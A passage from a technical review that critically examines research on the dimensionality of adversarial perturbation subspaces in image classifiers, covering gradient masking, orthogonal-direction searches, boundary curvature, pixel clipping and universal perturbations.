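- a standard network;
- a network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained partly on images perturbed by a one-step attack on the network itself, with ε up to 16;
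- a network trained in the same way, except that some of the perturbations came from two other networks, which stayed fixed. This is ensemble adversarial training.

The standard network had over 50 adversarial directions for 30% of the images. The sentence reporting this doesn't specify a budget. If it refers to the largest budget and the loss is linear, the sign attack would change the label of those images at an ε of about 2.3 or less, which is a very small change.

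For the network trained on its own one-step perturbations, at ε = 10 and above, the search found no adversarial directions for about 80% of the images, but at least 90 directions for most of the others. The ensemble-trained network had a large set of directions for only a small fraction of images.

These counts are for each network separately. Tramèr and colleagues tested one network's directions on another for the MNIST pairs but not for ImageNet, so there is no ImageNet figure comparable to the 25 shared directions. A standard network with 50 directions might share most or almost none of them with another network.

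### Why a count of zero can be wrong

Tramèr and colleagues attribute the zeros to gradient masking rather than to robustness on four images out of five. One-step adversarial training can reduce the training loss in two ways. The network may become robust, or its loss may become so sharply curved around each image that the gradient there is a poor guide to which perturbations would raise the loss. In the second case, the one-step attack produces weak perturbations, and the perturbed images are easy to classify.

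Several of their measurements point to the second outcome. On the standard network, the one-step attack reached 19% of the loss that a many-step attack achieved. On the network trained against the one-step attack, the share was 7%. That network's gradient had an average length of 0.17, compared with 0.10 for the standard network, so the attack was weaker because the gradient pointed in an unhelpful direction, not because it had vanished. Perturbations computed on Inception v4, which had no adversarial training, produced an error rate of 36.3% on the adversarially trained network, compared with 26.6% for the one-step attack using the network's own gradient.

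A small change to the attack removed much of the apparent robustness. Tramèr and colleagues used half the per-pixel limit for a random change to every pixel, computed the gradient at the new point, and used the other half for a step in the direction of the gradient's sign. With ε = 16, the error rate rose from 26.6% to 64.8%. An attack that took two gradient steps reached 58.3%, so a random first step worked better than a gradient step. On the standard network, the attack with two gradient steps worked better, with an error rate of 86.3% against 80.0%.

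These figures give a rough idea of how many of the zeros are false. The adversarially trained network misclassified 22.0% of unaltered images. Even if all of those stayed wrong under attack, the random-start attack must have caused errors on about 55% of the images the network had classified correctly (43 of every 78). The search for orthogonal directions found at least one for only about 20%. So for at least a third of correctly classified images, the count was zero even though an attack that computes only one gradient could find a perturbation within the same budget. This comparison is approximate because the two experiments used different samples of images. Stronger attacks would presumably find perturbations for more images.

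The method is vulnerable to masking because it takes all its candidates from one gradient, computed at the unaltered image. If that gradient is misleading, trying more patterns around it doesn't help. Testing every candidate on the network prevents false successes, but it can't find directions that aren't among the candidates.

Masking doesn't easily explain the images with 90 or more directions. The limit of 100 accounts for part of this second peak, since an image with 300 directions would be counted as having 100. It is also possible that many of these perturbations succeed for reasons unrelated to the gradient. The one-step attack raised the network's error rate by only 4.6 percentage points over its rate on unaltered images, which is about 6% of the images it had classified correctly. Yet about 20% of images had adversarial directions in the count. The comparison is loose because the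 attack used the gradient for a different label. Still, patterns that agree with the gradient on barely more than half the pixels may sometimes work where a full step fails. The same test with random patterns unrelated to the gradient would show whether this happens, but Tramèr and colleagues report no such control.

Masking also occurs on MNIST. After one-step adversarial training, the one-step attack's loss, as a share of the many-step attack's loss, fell from 17% to 0% for one convolutional network and from 25% to 0% for another, so a gradient-based count of dimensions would be almost worthless for either network.

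A search that doesn't use gradients can check for masking. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) tests every point of a grid over a slice of input space around an image, then runs a gradient-guided attack inside the same slice. If the grid finds errors that the attack misses, the gradients are probably misleading. This check is limited to about six dimensions, where ten points per axis already require a million tests, so it could cover only a few of the directions in a set of 100.

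### Fewer directions after ensemble training

In ensemble adversarial training, some of the perturbations come from other networks, so the network in training can't weaken them by distorting its own gradient. This reduced masking. On the ensemble-trained network used in the count, the one-step attack reached 13% of the many-step loss, up from 7% without the ensemble but below the standard network's 19%. On another ensemble-trained network, which used three fixed networks instead of two, it reached 18%. Two gradient steps also beat a random step followed by a gradient step, as they do on a standard network.

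The low count means that few of the directions built around the network's own gradient succeed. It doesn't support the broader conclusion Tramèr and colleagues draw, that their training shrinks the space of adversarial examples as a whole. They found that ensemble-trained networks were about as vulnerable to the random-start attack as the earlier adversarially trained network, which had an error rate of 64.8% under that attack. Adversarial perturbations therefore remained around most images, including many for which the search found few or none.

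The evidence for a benefit against transferred attacks is better, though it comes from error rates. Tramèr and colleagues attacked each network with perturbations from networks not used in its training. The highest error rate was 51.2% for the standard network, 40.8% after ordinary one-step adversarial training and 34.0% after the ensemble version.

### Later counts and robust networks

The Hadamard method has had little use since. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* applied it to groups of five convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, with ε equal to 0.03, 0.06 and 0.09 of the full brightness range. The results appear only as graphs, but groups with differing gradients have the lower count at all three values of ε. One of the listed set sizes, 25, must be a mistake, because no regular Hadamard matrix has an odd size above 1. It was probably meant to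 be 16.

A lower count gave little protection at the largest perturbation budget. When the attacker computed many-step perturbations on a separately trained group, the diverse group's accuracy was 5.6% at ε = 0.09, compared with 2.8% for ordinary training. The difference was much larger at ε = 0.03, where the accuracies were 51.4% and 9.5%.

For a network that withstands stronger attacks, the best available numbers come from Paiton and colleagues, whose search doesn't depend on a single gradient. They compared a standard CIFAR-10 network with an adversarially trained one, using an ℓ2 budget. Their accuracy figures imply the following shares of correctly classified images for which the first and the tenth direction fool the network:

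| ℓ2 budget | Standard, first | Standard, tenth | Adversarially trained, first | Adversarially trained, tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 98% | 89% | 12% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 28% | 4% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 60% | 19% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 97% | 81% |

At a budget of 0.5, the size used in adversarial training, the standard network has at least ten orthogonal adversarial directions around every image, while the adversarially trained network has that many around almost none. At a budget of 2, the adversarially trained network has at least ten around most images. Adversarial training increased the perturbation size needed along these directions to fool the network, but testing only the smaller budget would have suggested that it had removed them.

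The three Inception networks seem to be the only ImageNet classifiers with published Hadamard counts, and newer ones would make better test cases. In 2017, training against many-step attacks had not yet worked at ImageNet scale. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) uses four ImageNet classifiers, two convolutional networks and two transformers, trained against a three-step attack with ε = 4/255. One-step training has also improved. In *Subspace Adversarial Training*, Li et al. restricted training to a chosen subspace and reached over 51% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against a 50-step attack with ε = 8/255. Masking would be less likely to explain a low count for networks like these.

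*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) reports a much larger dimension for a standard ImageNet network, over 130,000 out of 150,528 for a ResNet-50. This figure measures how widely the inputs that the network confidently assigns to one class spread through the input space. Natural images of a class have a dimension of about 20 by the same measure. Neither number counts adversarial directions around a single image, so the 130,000 can't be compared with the 50 or 100 found for Inception v3.

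## Other searches for orthogonal directions and the effect of pixel clipping

GAAS divides the gradient equally among many weaker perturbations. A more obvious, greedy method finds the best perturbation, then the best one perpendicular to it, and so on. If the boundary is flat, the greedy search stops after one direction, however large the budget, while GAAS finds more directions as the budget grows.

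The two kinds of count therefore measure different things. GAAS can find many orthogonal directions simply because the boundary is close, whereas a greedy search finds many only if the boundary bends or there are several boundaries.

### Greedy searches near the image

Tramèr and colleagues tried two greedy methods on their fully connected MNIST networks. One replaced the straight-line approximation of the loss with a quadratic one and looked for the perturbation r that maximises

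r·g + ½ rᵀHr, with ‖r‖₂ ≤ ε.

H is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how the gradient changes as the image changes. After finding a solution r₁, they projected g and H onto the space perpendicular to r₁ to remove their components along r₁, then solved the problem again.

Most networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive values unchanged and set negative values to zero. The Hessian of such a network's scores is zero wherever it exists, so Tramèr and colleagues used smooth units in the source network, but the entries of H were still tiny. The best perturbation pointed almost exactly along the gradient, so projection removed nearly all of g, and the remaining curvature was too weak to change the label. The search found an average of 1.00 direction per image, of which 0.95 also fooled the target. The high transfer rate is unsurprising, since the direction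 found was nearly the same as the one used by the ordinary gradient attack.

This result doesn't rule out other perpendicular perturbations, because H describes the loss at the unaltered image. A boundary that starts to bend some distance from that image may not affect H.

The other method follows a technique by Osbert Bastani and colleagues. It searches only the region around the image where a ReLU network is exactly linear. Within that region, it uses a convex program (an optimisation problem that can be solved reliably) to look for a perturbation that stays within the budget and gives the runner-up class a higher score than the original class. (The paper prints the inequality for the scores the wrong way round.) Each later run also requires the new perturbation to be perpendicular to the earlier ones, and the search ends when no solution exists.

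This search found a perturbation for 93% of images, with an average of 2.58 perpendicular directions and a maximum of 47. Only 17% of single perturbations transferred, and the target model shared 0.45 directions on average. For 70% of the images, none of the directions transferred.

The method finds few directions because the linear region often ends before it reaches the decision boundary. On the network with four hidden layers, the program had no solution within a budget of 5 for any image tested, although the one-step attack always succeeded. The paper doesn't explain the low transfer rate, but there are two likely reasons. First, the program accepts perturbations that barely cross the source network's decision boundary, a weakness that GAAS perturbations share. Second, the constraints come from the source network's linear region, and a separately trained network divides the input space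 differently.

Tramèr and colleagues add that every perturbation of length ε in the span of these directions is adversarial. This claim seems too strong, because the span includes the reverse of each direction, which lowers the runner-up's score relative to the original class.

For malware classifiers with binary inputs, dividing the influential features into separate groups, one per perturbation, makes the perturbations orthogonal. This method produced an average of 42 perturbations per program, of which 22 transferred.

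### Fifty directions around every CIFAR-10 image

Paiton and colleagues also search greedily, but they test the network itself at each step rather than an approximation of it. Their 2026 paper follows an earlier one, *The Geometry of Adversarial Subspaces* (2021). To find direction number m, they minimise

1/L(x + δ) + κ‖δ‖

under three conditions: the network must mislabel x + δ, every pixel must stay between 0 and 1, and δ must be perpendicular to all the directions already found. L is the loss, so the first term rewards a confident mistake, while the second penalises length. A binary search sets the balance κ between them. The solver handles all the conditions together, so nothing has to be trimmed afterwards.

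They applied this to normally and adversarially trained versions of two CIFAR-10 convolutional networks, a ResNet-50 and a larger WideResNet-70, using 100 test images, ten per class. They stopped the search once it had found 50 perpendicular directions for each image, so the true number is at least 50 and could be much larger.

The fifty directions are hard to explain unless the boundaries bend or consist of many pieces at different angles. If each of the nine wrong labels had one flat boundary, every new perturbation would lie in the span of the nine directions that lead straight to those boundaries, and the search would end after nine steps. This argument isn't exact, because pixel limits can push a solution slightly outside that span.

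The distance needed to fool the network grows slowly from one direction to the next. On the normally trained ResNet-50, a perturbation of length 0.1 along the first direction fools the network on 46% of correctly classified images, compared with 12% for the tenth. At a length of 0.25, the tenth direction fools it on most images, so the typical distance grows by a factor of less than about 2.5 over ten directions. The perturbations became visible to a person only beyond direction 50 for the normally trained network, and at around direction 20 for the adversarially trained one.

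On MNIST, the distances are larger and grow faster. The accuracies that Paiton and colleagues report for a normally trained network imply these shares of correctly classified images for which each direction works:

| Length | Direction 1 | Direction 2 | Direction 3 | Direction 5 | Direction 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 81% | 51% | 15% | 5% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 85% | 67% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% | 83% |

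The last column may be somewhat too high, perhaps because the average leaves out images for which the search found no tenth direction. At a length of 4, direction 10 works slightly more often than direction 9, which shouldn't happen in a search that takes the nearest boundary first.

The second column shows that this search found a working second direction within a length of 4 for every image, whereas the quadratic search of 2017 found none within a length of 5. The networks differ, but the simplest explanation is that the quadratic formula couldn't predict the shape of a boundary several units away.

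Paiton and colleagues repeated the MNIST search on networks trained from five random starting points. For a given image, the distances to the decision boundary varied less between networks than between images for a single network. However, two networks could have boundaries at the same distances in entirely different directions, and the experiment didn't test whether one network's perturbations fooled another.

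Paiton and colleagues also drew 100 random mixtures of the directions in each subspace and searched along each mixture for a boundary. The distances rose smoothly as the subspace grew, although for some images the boundary was much further away between two directions than along either. They conclude that the boundary is close to the image throughout a large subspace. This conclusion needs qualifying for the normally trained network, because they recorded a distance only if the boundary lay within the valid pixel range, which presumably excluded the more distant boundaries. In some subspaces, as few as 40% of the sampled directions met this condition, fewer than the half that could cross a single flat boundary.

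### Curvature along the directions found

A greedy search can only succeed where the boundary bends, so the subspace it finds should be unusually curved. To check this, Paiton and colleagues measured principal curvatures, which describe how sharply a surface bends along each of several perpendicular directions. A sphere of radius R has a curvature of 1/R in every direction, and a flat surface has zero. In their convention, the boundary wraps around the image where the curvature is positive and bends away from it where the curvature is negative.

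Suppose the nearest boundary point is at a distance of 0.1 and a circular boundary also crosses a perpendicular direction at 0.2. The circle then has a radius of 0.25 and a curvature of 4. If the boundary were nearly flat in most directions, this curvature wouldn't show up in an average over thousands of them, so Paiton and colleagues also computed curvature within chosen subspaces. If s is the matrix that contains all the curvature information at a boundary point, and P projects onto the subspace, then P s Pᵀ describes the curvature within the subspace.

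They did this for 50 CIFAR-10 images with ten directions each, using networks with smooth units. Curvature was more extreme in the adversarial subspaces than in random ones. Adversarial training flattened the boundary, and the difference from ordinary training was clearer in the adversarial subspaces. The boundary was also more curved near adversarial examples than at points between two ordinary test images. These results fit the idea that the search finds directions in which the boundary bends.

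The sign is more puzzling, because the average curvature in the adversarial subspaces of normally trained networks was negative, while positive curvature is what brings a boundary within reach of perpendicular perturbations. This may be partly because the curvature was measured at the boundary points nearest the images. Positive curvature at such a point can't exceed 1 divided by its distance from the image, since a boundary that curved more tightly around the image would have a nearer point elsewhere. Negative curvature has no such limit. The average can also be negative even when a few directions have strong positive curvature, and a search needs only those few.

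*Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017) reports curvature of the opposite sign, positive on average, in a small subspace common to many images. Both findings can be true because the two studies selected directions differently. The 2017 researchers built their subspace from directions in which the boundary had large positive curvature around a set of training images, then checked that the pattern held for new images. Paiton and colleagues selected directions separately for each image, based on a short distance to the boundary.

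Paiton and colleagues also dispute an older curvature formula, from a 2019 thesis by Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli, a co-author of the universal perturbation paper. They tested it on spheres, whose curvature is known. For a ten-dimensional sphere of radius 10, every curvature should be 0.1, but the formula's average error was about 150,000. The pattern of errors across different spheres suggests that the formula is right in all the directions along the surface and badly wrong only in the perpendicular direction, which isn't part of the boundary. If so, the error did not necessarily reverse the sign of earlier results within subspaces that lie along the boundary.

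### Clipping and the GAAS count

The same paper includes an objection to GAAS itself. An MNIST perturbation can make a black pixel darker than black or a white one brighter than white, so Tramèr and colleagues clip every altered image, setting values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. Clipping can change the direction of a perturbation. On two black pixels, for example, the changes (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5) are perpendicular. Clipping leaves the first unchanged but turns the second into (0.5, 0), reducing the angle between them from 90 to 45 degrees.

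Paiton and colleagues generated GAAS perturbations for 100 MNIST test images and found that no pair was still exactly perpendicular after clipping. They conclude that the 2017 results on dimension and transfer rest on "ill-defined subspaces".

An angle of 89.9 degrees between two perturbations is not exactly orthogonal, but the difference hardly matters, so the size of the change in angle that clipping causes is more important. A rough estimate is possible for an image made only of pure black and pure white pixels, if each perturbation spreads over many pixels and its changes follow a bell curve centred on zero. Clipping then removes about half the changes, and the cosine between two originally perpendicular perturbations becomes 1/π, or about 0.32, which is an angle of 71 degrees. Real digits have some grey pixels, so the change in angle would be a little smaller, but it would still be substantial.

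One defence of the count is that the clipped perturbations remain linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. This is true in the estimate above, because vectors with equal pairwise cosines of 0.32 span as many dimensions as there are vectors, so 44 perturbations still span 44 dimensions.

But linear independence is too weak to support the original interpretation, since even a very narrow cone contains 784 linearly independent directions, all nearly parallel. A cone whose edge is 56 degrees from its axis can contain only three perpendicular directions, but it can contain hundreds that are 71 degrees from one another, because directions with that spacing can all lie within 56 degrees of a common axis, however many there are. Lemma 1 does not limit the number of directions when the angles between them are this small.

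The common axis corresponds visually to fading the digit. After clipping, black pixels can only become lighter and white pixels can only become darker, so every perturbation fades the digit a little. If fading alone fooled the network, GAAS could find many perturbations that all succeeded for the same reason.

Another experiment by Tramèr and colleagues suggests that fading could help a perturbation cross the boundary but would rarely be enough by itself. They measured how far an image must move towards a random noise image before its label changes. For a digit, this movement is mostly fading with some noise added. The distance was greater than the distance in the direction of the nearest digit of another class, which was about 4 for their simplest classifier. In the estimate above, the fading shared by all the perturbations has a length of only about 2.

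Clipping also weakens the attack, because it shortens a perturbation of length 5 to about 3.5 and removes roughly half its movement along the gradient. The count of 44 could therefore be higher or lower than it would have been without clipping, and which one can't be determined from the published figures. A direct test would be to apply the average of the clipped perturbations on its own and measure how often it succeeds.

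The objection doesn't undermine some of the 2017 results. Every success was a valid image that a network mislabelled. The share of perturbations that transferred doesn't depend on the angles between them, because it compares how two networks respond to the same clipped images. Clipping probably also affects the ImageNet counts less, because photographs have fewer pixels at the extremes of brightness than MNIST images do, and the Hadamard construction changed each pixel by at most 16 brightness levels. But the MNIST experiment can't support the exact statement that 25 perpendicular perturbations fool both networks.

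### A subspace computed from the network's weights

All the searches so far start from an image and look for perturbations that work. Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, instead compute a small subspace from the network's weights and its response to the image, then ask whether attacks depend on that subspace.

Their method rewrites each layer of ReLUs. Let z be the list of values entering the layer, and let v be the negative part of z, scaled to length 1. The layer's output is then

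σ(z) = z − (v·z)v.

If z is (2, −3, 1, −4), its negative part is (0, −3, 0, −4), which has length 5, so v is (0, −0.6, 0, −0.8). The inner product v·z is 5, and subtracting 5v from z gives (2, 0, 1, 0), which is the output of a ReLU layer. The name comes from the Householder reflection that turns z into its absolute value, and the formula follows from that reflection.

Each layer now consists of a plain pass-through minus a correction along a single direction. Multiplying out the whole network gives one part with no ReLUs at all and another that contains all the corrections. With L layers of weights, the correction part responds to at most L − 1 directions in the input. For layer ℓ, the direction is

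ψ_ℓ = W₁ᵀ W₂ᵀ … W_ℓᵀ (σ(z_ℓ) − z_ℓ),

where the W's are the weights of the successive layers. This carries the layer's correction back to the pixels.

Johnson and Rim describe these as the directions that the network amplifies most, but the derivation doesn't quite establish this. The formula is exact at the image, but v changes when the image does. In the example, adding (0, 0.4, 0, −0.3) to z leaves the true output unchanged because both affected values remain negative, whereas the formula with the old v would pass the whole change to the output. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the directions matter for attacks.

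Their test network was a convolutional MNIST classifier with 99.48% accuracy. Its pooling steps keep the largest value in each small patch. They had to rewrite these steps as ReLU layers, which brought the number of directions to seven. They attacked the network with AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, and allowed perturbations of up to a tenth of the image's ℓ2 norm, typically about 0.9. The attack succeeded on 28.01% of test images.

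They then deleted the part of each perturbation that lay in the seven-dimensional subspace, and the attack's success rate fell to 9.20%. When they instead deleted the part in a random subspace of the same dimension, the median success rate over five trials was 25.42%, so the attack depends more on the chosen subspace than on a random one.

A removal test like this shows which part of a perturbation is necessary to fool the network, whereas a count shows only that each of several perturbations is sufficient. If the boundary is flat, GAAS may count 25 directions, even though removing the gradient's direction alone would make every one of those perturbations fail.

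Johnson and Rim also tried the seven directions as attacks by moving each image forwards and backwards along each one. At the budget they gave AutoAttack, this fooled the network on only 0.64% of images. With steps of up to three times that length, it fooled the network on 7.79%, compared with 1.88% for random directions. A count of successful perturbations among the seven would therefore be close to zero for most images, even though removing these directions disabled two thirds of the attacks.

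The test does not fully support their conclusion that adversarial perturbations largely lie in this subspace. A random seven-dimensional subspace contains on average less than 1% of a perturbation's squared length, but this one may contain much more. If so, removing it also makes the perturbation considerably shorter. AutoAttack's own success rate drops to 11.08% when the budget is a quarter smaller, so removing the subspace had about the same effect as reducing the budget by 30%. A stricter control would shorten each perturbation by the same amount as the removal does, without changing its direction.

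The deletion also came after the attack had finished, so the attacker could not adapt. A new search confined to the other 777 dimensions might have found replacements. The greedy search of Paiton and colleagues does adapt, because each step looks for the best perturbation orthogonal to all the earlier directions. On their normally trained MNIST network, after seven directions had been excluded, the eighth still fooled the network on 81% of correctly classified images at a length of 6, but on only 6% at a length of 2. A few directions may therefore be necessary for small perturbations but replaceable for large ones, and Johnson and Rim tested only small perturbations.

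Their training experiment is some evidence that few other directions can replace the seven at that scale. They trained a network to respond less to the corrections behind the seven directions, then ran AutoAttack without restricting its search. At the same budget as in the removal test, this network's accuracy was 88.47%, compared with 71.47% for the original network. Adversarial training with a 40-step attack reached 93.69%. At a 50% larger budget, the gap between the two training methods widened from about 5 percentage points to almost 16, as expected if larger perturbations can succeed along other directions.

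Johnson and Rim cite the 2017 work as a reason to expect a small subspace. They describe it as evidence that adversarial perturbations on MNIST occupy only tens of dimensions. GAAS doesn't show this, because it gives only a minimum number of dimensions. The counts of seven and 25 are compatible, but neither confirms the other.

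## Subspaces that work for many images at once

The searches described so far work on one image at a time, and the directions they find for one image may not work on others. An attacker who wants a fixed set of directions for a whole data set has to look for what the gradients at different images have in common.

### Stacking gradients from many images

The standard procedure starts by taking n images and finding the network's most sensitive direction at each. This can be the loss gradient, or the boundary normal, which is the direction at right angles to the nearest part of the decision boundary. The researcher scales each direction to length 1 and writes it as a row of a matrix. A singular value decomposition then finds perpendicular directions, called singular vectors, in order of how much of the rows they account for. If the rows are g₁, …, gₙ, the first singular vector is the unit vector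 v that maximises

(g₁·v)² + … + (gₙ·v)².

The second does the same among directions perpendicular to the first, and so on. The square root of each sum is the corresponding singular value. Because every row has length 1, the squared singular values add up to n, and s_k is the first k values' share of that total.

Suppose three images have gradient directions (1, 0, 0), (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0.8, −0.6, 0). The sums of squares along the three axes are 2.28, 0.72 and 0, so the first axis accounts for 76% of the total (s₁) and the first two together for 100% (s₂). All three gradients lie in the plane of these two shared directions, and most of each gradient's squared length is along the first.

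The attacker keeps the first k singular vectors and builds every perturbation from them. For a linear classifier with two classes, one vector is enough because all the rows lie along the same line. If the rows pointed in unrelated directions, no vector would do much better than the others, and the singular values would fall slowly.

### A hundred directions for an ImageNet classifier

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, used this procedure to explain why a single perturbation can fool a network on most images. They built such perturbations by going through a set of training images. Whenever the current perturbation failed on an image, they added the smallest further change that pushed that image across the boundary, then shrank the total to fit the budget. With 10,000 images and an ℓ∞ limit of 10 on the 0–255 scale, the result changed the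 labels of 93.3% of unseen images for a network called CaffeNet. The lowest figure among six networks was 77.8%, for VGG-19. (These fooling rates count every change of label, whether or not the original label was correct.)

They then stacked CaffeNet's boundary normals into a matrix. Its singular values fell much faster than those of a matrix of random directions, which suggested that a small subspace contains most of the normals. To test this, they drew a random vector of ℓ2 length 2,000 from the span of the first 100 singular vectors and added it to images not used in the decomposition. It changed the labels of nearly 38% of them, compared with 10% for random vectors from the whole input space. A universal perturbation of the same length changed the labels of 85%.

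A rough calculation suggests that the 38% is close to what one would expect if the 100 directions captured most of the normals. The paper's figures imply that a typical image lies about 50 from its nearest boundary. A random vector in a 100-dimensional span has a typical cosine of 0.1 with any given direction in that span, so a vector of length 2,000 moves the image about 200 towards or away from the boundary. If the span contained every normal and all boundaries were flat, about 40% of images would cross. The maximum would be 50%, because half of all random vectors point away from the boundary. By the same reasoning, random vectors from the whole space should almost never succeed, but they fooled the network on 10% of images. Some images must therefore lie much nearer to a boundary than 50, or the boundaries must bend.

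Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues chose to use 100 directions and give no fooling rate for 50 or 500. Far fewer directions can be enough, since in one experiment in *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019), random vectors from the span of five singular vectors had a fooling rate of 36%. The rate was only 1.7% in another experiment, where the singular values fell more slowly. The size of a useful subspace thus depends on how quickly the singular values fall.

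Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, computed a single perturbation direction from the Jacobian of a hidden layer, a matrix of how strongly each unit in that layer responds to a change in each pixel. They stacked the Jacobians for 64 images and looked for the perturbation that would change the layer's output most under a limit on each pixel. With an ℓ∞ limit of 10, it changed 60% of labels for VGG-19, 52% for VGG-16 and 44% for ResNet-50. For VGG-19, 16 images already gave 56%, so the leading direction hardly depends on which images go into the matrix. They didn't test the second or third direction, so their result shows only that the dimension is at least one.

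Some of these directions also work on other networks. The perturbation that Khrulkov and Oseledets computed on VGG-19 changed 60% of VGG-16's labels and 47% of ResNet-50's, more than either network's own best perturbation did. The VGG-19 perturbation from the earlier algorithm changed at least 53% of labels on each of the five other networks. Both papers' figures include images on which the perturbation failed to fool the source network, so they are not transfer rates in the sense used for the MNIST counts.

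### How much of each gradient the leading directions contain

A fast fall in the singular values is a statement about the average image. Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2023), in *Origins of Low-Dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that it also implies something about most individual images. Their Theorem 1 concerns the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix of gradient directions. If one leaves the average gradient in, these are the singular vectors of the stacked matrix, and s_k is the sum of the k largest eigenvalues. For any α below √s_k, the theorem states that the leading k directions contain at least a fraction α of the gradient's length for a share of images no smaller than

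1 − (1 − s_k)/(1 − α²).

To prove the formula, let Z be the length of the part of an image's gradient direction that lies in the span. The average of Z² over all images is s_k. Let p be the share of images for which Z is at least α. Z² is at most 1 for these images and at most α² for the rest, so s_k ≤ p + (1 − p)α². Solving for p gives the formula.

Suppose 100 directions account for 80% of the total, so s_k = 0.8. Setting α to 0.5 gives 1 − 0.2/0.75, or 73%. For at least 73% of images, then, the gradient's projection onto the span of those directions is at least half as long as the gradient itself. With a random 100-dimensional subspace of a 150,528-dimensional input space, the projection would typically be under 3% as long as the gradient. The guarantee can't exceed 80% however small α is, because the gradients of the remaining 20% of images might lie entirely outside the span.

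With a flat boundary, an attacker who can use only half the gradient's length needs twice the budget. So if 90% of images lie within a distance of 1 from the boundary, a budget of 2 is enough to fool the classifier on at least 63% of images. The 63% is the 90% minus the 27% of images that the theorem doesn't cover, assuming the worst case, where all of the 27% are among the 90%.

The theorem's guarantee depends on whether the covariance matrix is computed with the mean subtracted. Subtracting it is standard, but a linear classifier's gradient direction never varies, so all the eigenvalues would be zero. The theorem would then be true but guarantee nothing, even though one direction is enough for a linear classifier. The proof also states that the average of Z² equals s_k, which holds exactly only if the mean is not subtracted. Dohmatob and colleagues subtract the mean in one description of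 their experiments but not in another.

They present the theorem as a justification for universal perturbations, but it supports a weaker claim. Their definition of the fooling rate allows a different perturbation from the subspace for each image, whereas a universal perturbation is the same for all of them. Even when k is 1, the attacker may add the pattern to some images and subtract it from others.

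For curved boundaries, they need a limit on how much the gradient changes within the budget. If it changes by at most θ and its length is at least β, the useful fraction drops from α to α − θ/β. In the example above, a change of up to 30% of the gradient's length would reduce the fraction from 0.5 to 0.2 and raise the budget the attacker needs from 2 to 5. They could prove such limits only for networks with random weights in the intermediate layers and for two-layer networks whose weights stay close to their random starting values. They say they can't yet extend the theory to fully trained networks.

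Their experiments do include trained networks. For a convolutional network that separates handwritten 0s from 8s, the largest eigenvalue was much larger than the rest, and the fooling rate along the corresponding direction rose quickly with the budget. The measured rates stayed above the theoretical minimum, which they calculated with θ set to zero, as if the gradient never changed. However, a two-class problem is a favourable case, and fooling an ImageNet classifier may require many more directions because it has a thousand classes and many more boundaries.

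### Adding or subtracting the same pattern

Adding a pattern to an image and subtracting it can both fool the network only because the boundaries are curved. *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations*, a follow-up to the 2016 work, argues that universal perturbations behave like random vectors from the subspace of shared positive curvature described earlier. The perturbations from the original algorithm do lie along such strongly curved directions, even though the algorithm doesn't measure curvature.

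Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, plotted a network's class scores as they moved CIFAR-10 images along such directions. Either adding or subtracting one pattern of scattered streaks changed the network's label from bird to frog, and the score curves had nearly the same shape for different images. The pattern seems to act as evidence for "frog" more or less regardless of the rest of the picture. This would explain why Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues observed that universal perturbations push most images into a few dominant labels.

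### Are these the directions used for classification?

Jetley and colleagues claim that networks are vulnerable along the same directions that they use to classify ordinary images. They first kept only the part of each image that lay within a chosen set of directions and measured the network's accuracy. A relatively small number of the most curved directions was often enough to bring accuracy close to normal, while the flattest directions were much less useful. The pattern was the same when they replaced the curvature analysis with a singular value decomposition of stacked perturbations from DeepFool, an attack that approximates the shortest route across the decision boundary.

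In a second test, DeepFool found short perturbations when confined to the span of the leading singular vectors, but needed much longer ones when confined to the span of the trailing vectors.

The second test, the confined attack, is better evidence for their claim because it measures how strongly this particular network responds to a change in each subspace. The first test keeps the leading directions, which also contain much of the image. For MNIST and CIFAR, the subspaces where short perturbations worked were those where the images had large components. Keeping those directions keeps the picture recognisable, so most classifiers would do well on it.

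They report those results as curves and give exact figures for a related experiment, in which they removed dimensions by shrinking images. They reduced 2,000 ImageNet test images to a smaller size, enlarged them again and passed them to AlexNet, an early convolutional network. The attack used DeepFool perturbations computed without the shrinking step, at their original length and then at 5 and 10 times that length:

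| Side in pixels after shrinking | Dimensions kept | Accuracy without attack | Labels changed, original length | 5 times the length | 10 times the length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 227 (no shrinking) | 100% | 57.75% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 200 | 78% | 55.80% | 32.75% | 94.35% | 97.65% |
| 150 | 44% | 53.50% | 35.55% | 89.25% | 95.65% |
| 120 | 28% | 51.75% | 36.15% | 82.95% | 92.90% |
| 100 | 19% | 48.10% | 41.65% | 74.80% | 88.30% |

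Discarding about four fifths of the dimensions lowered the network's accuracy by less than 10 percentage points. It also stopped most of the attacks at their original length, but lengthening the perturbations restored most of their effect. At five times the original length, the perturbations still had only about 1% of the average image's norm.

The column for the original length can mislead because it counts any change from the network's prediction on the unaltered image, including changes that shrinking the image would have caused without an attack. This probably explains why the figures rise as the images get smaller, even though the perturbations get weaker. Without a baseline for unattacked images, one can't tell how much of the 41.65% was due to the perturbation.

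Shrinking to 100 pixels reduced the average norm of the perturbations from 64 to 38 but that of the images only from about 26,800 to 26,000. A large part of each perturbation therefore lay in fine detail that contributes little to an image's norm. Removing that detail lowered accuracy, which supports the conclusion that a defence can't delete the vulnerable directions without losing accuracy. The experiment doesn't establish that the vulnerable directions are exactly the ones useful for classification, because shrinking removes fine detail of every kind, whether or not the network uses it.

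### A shared space learned from the data

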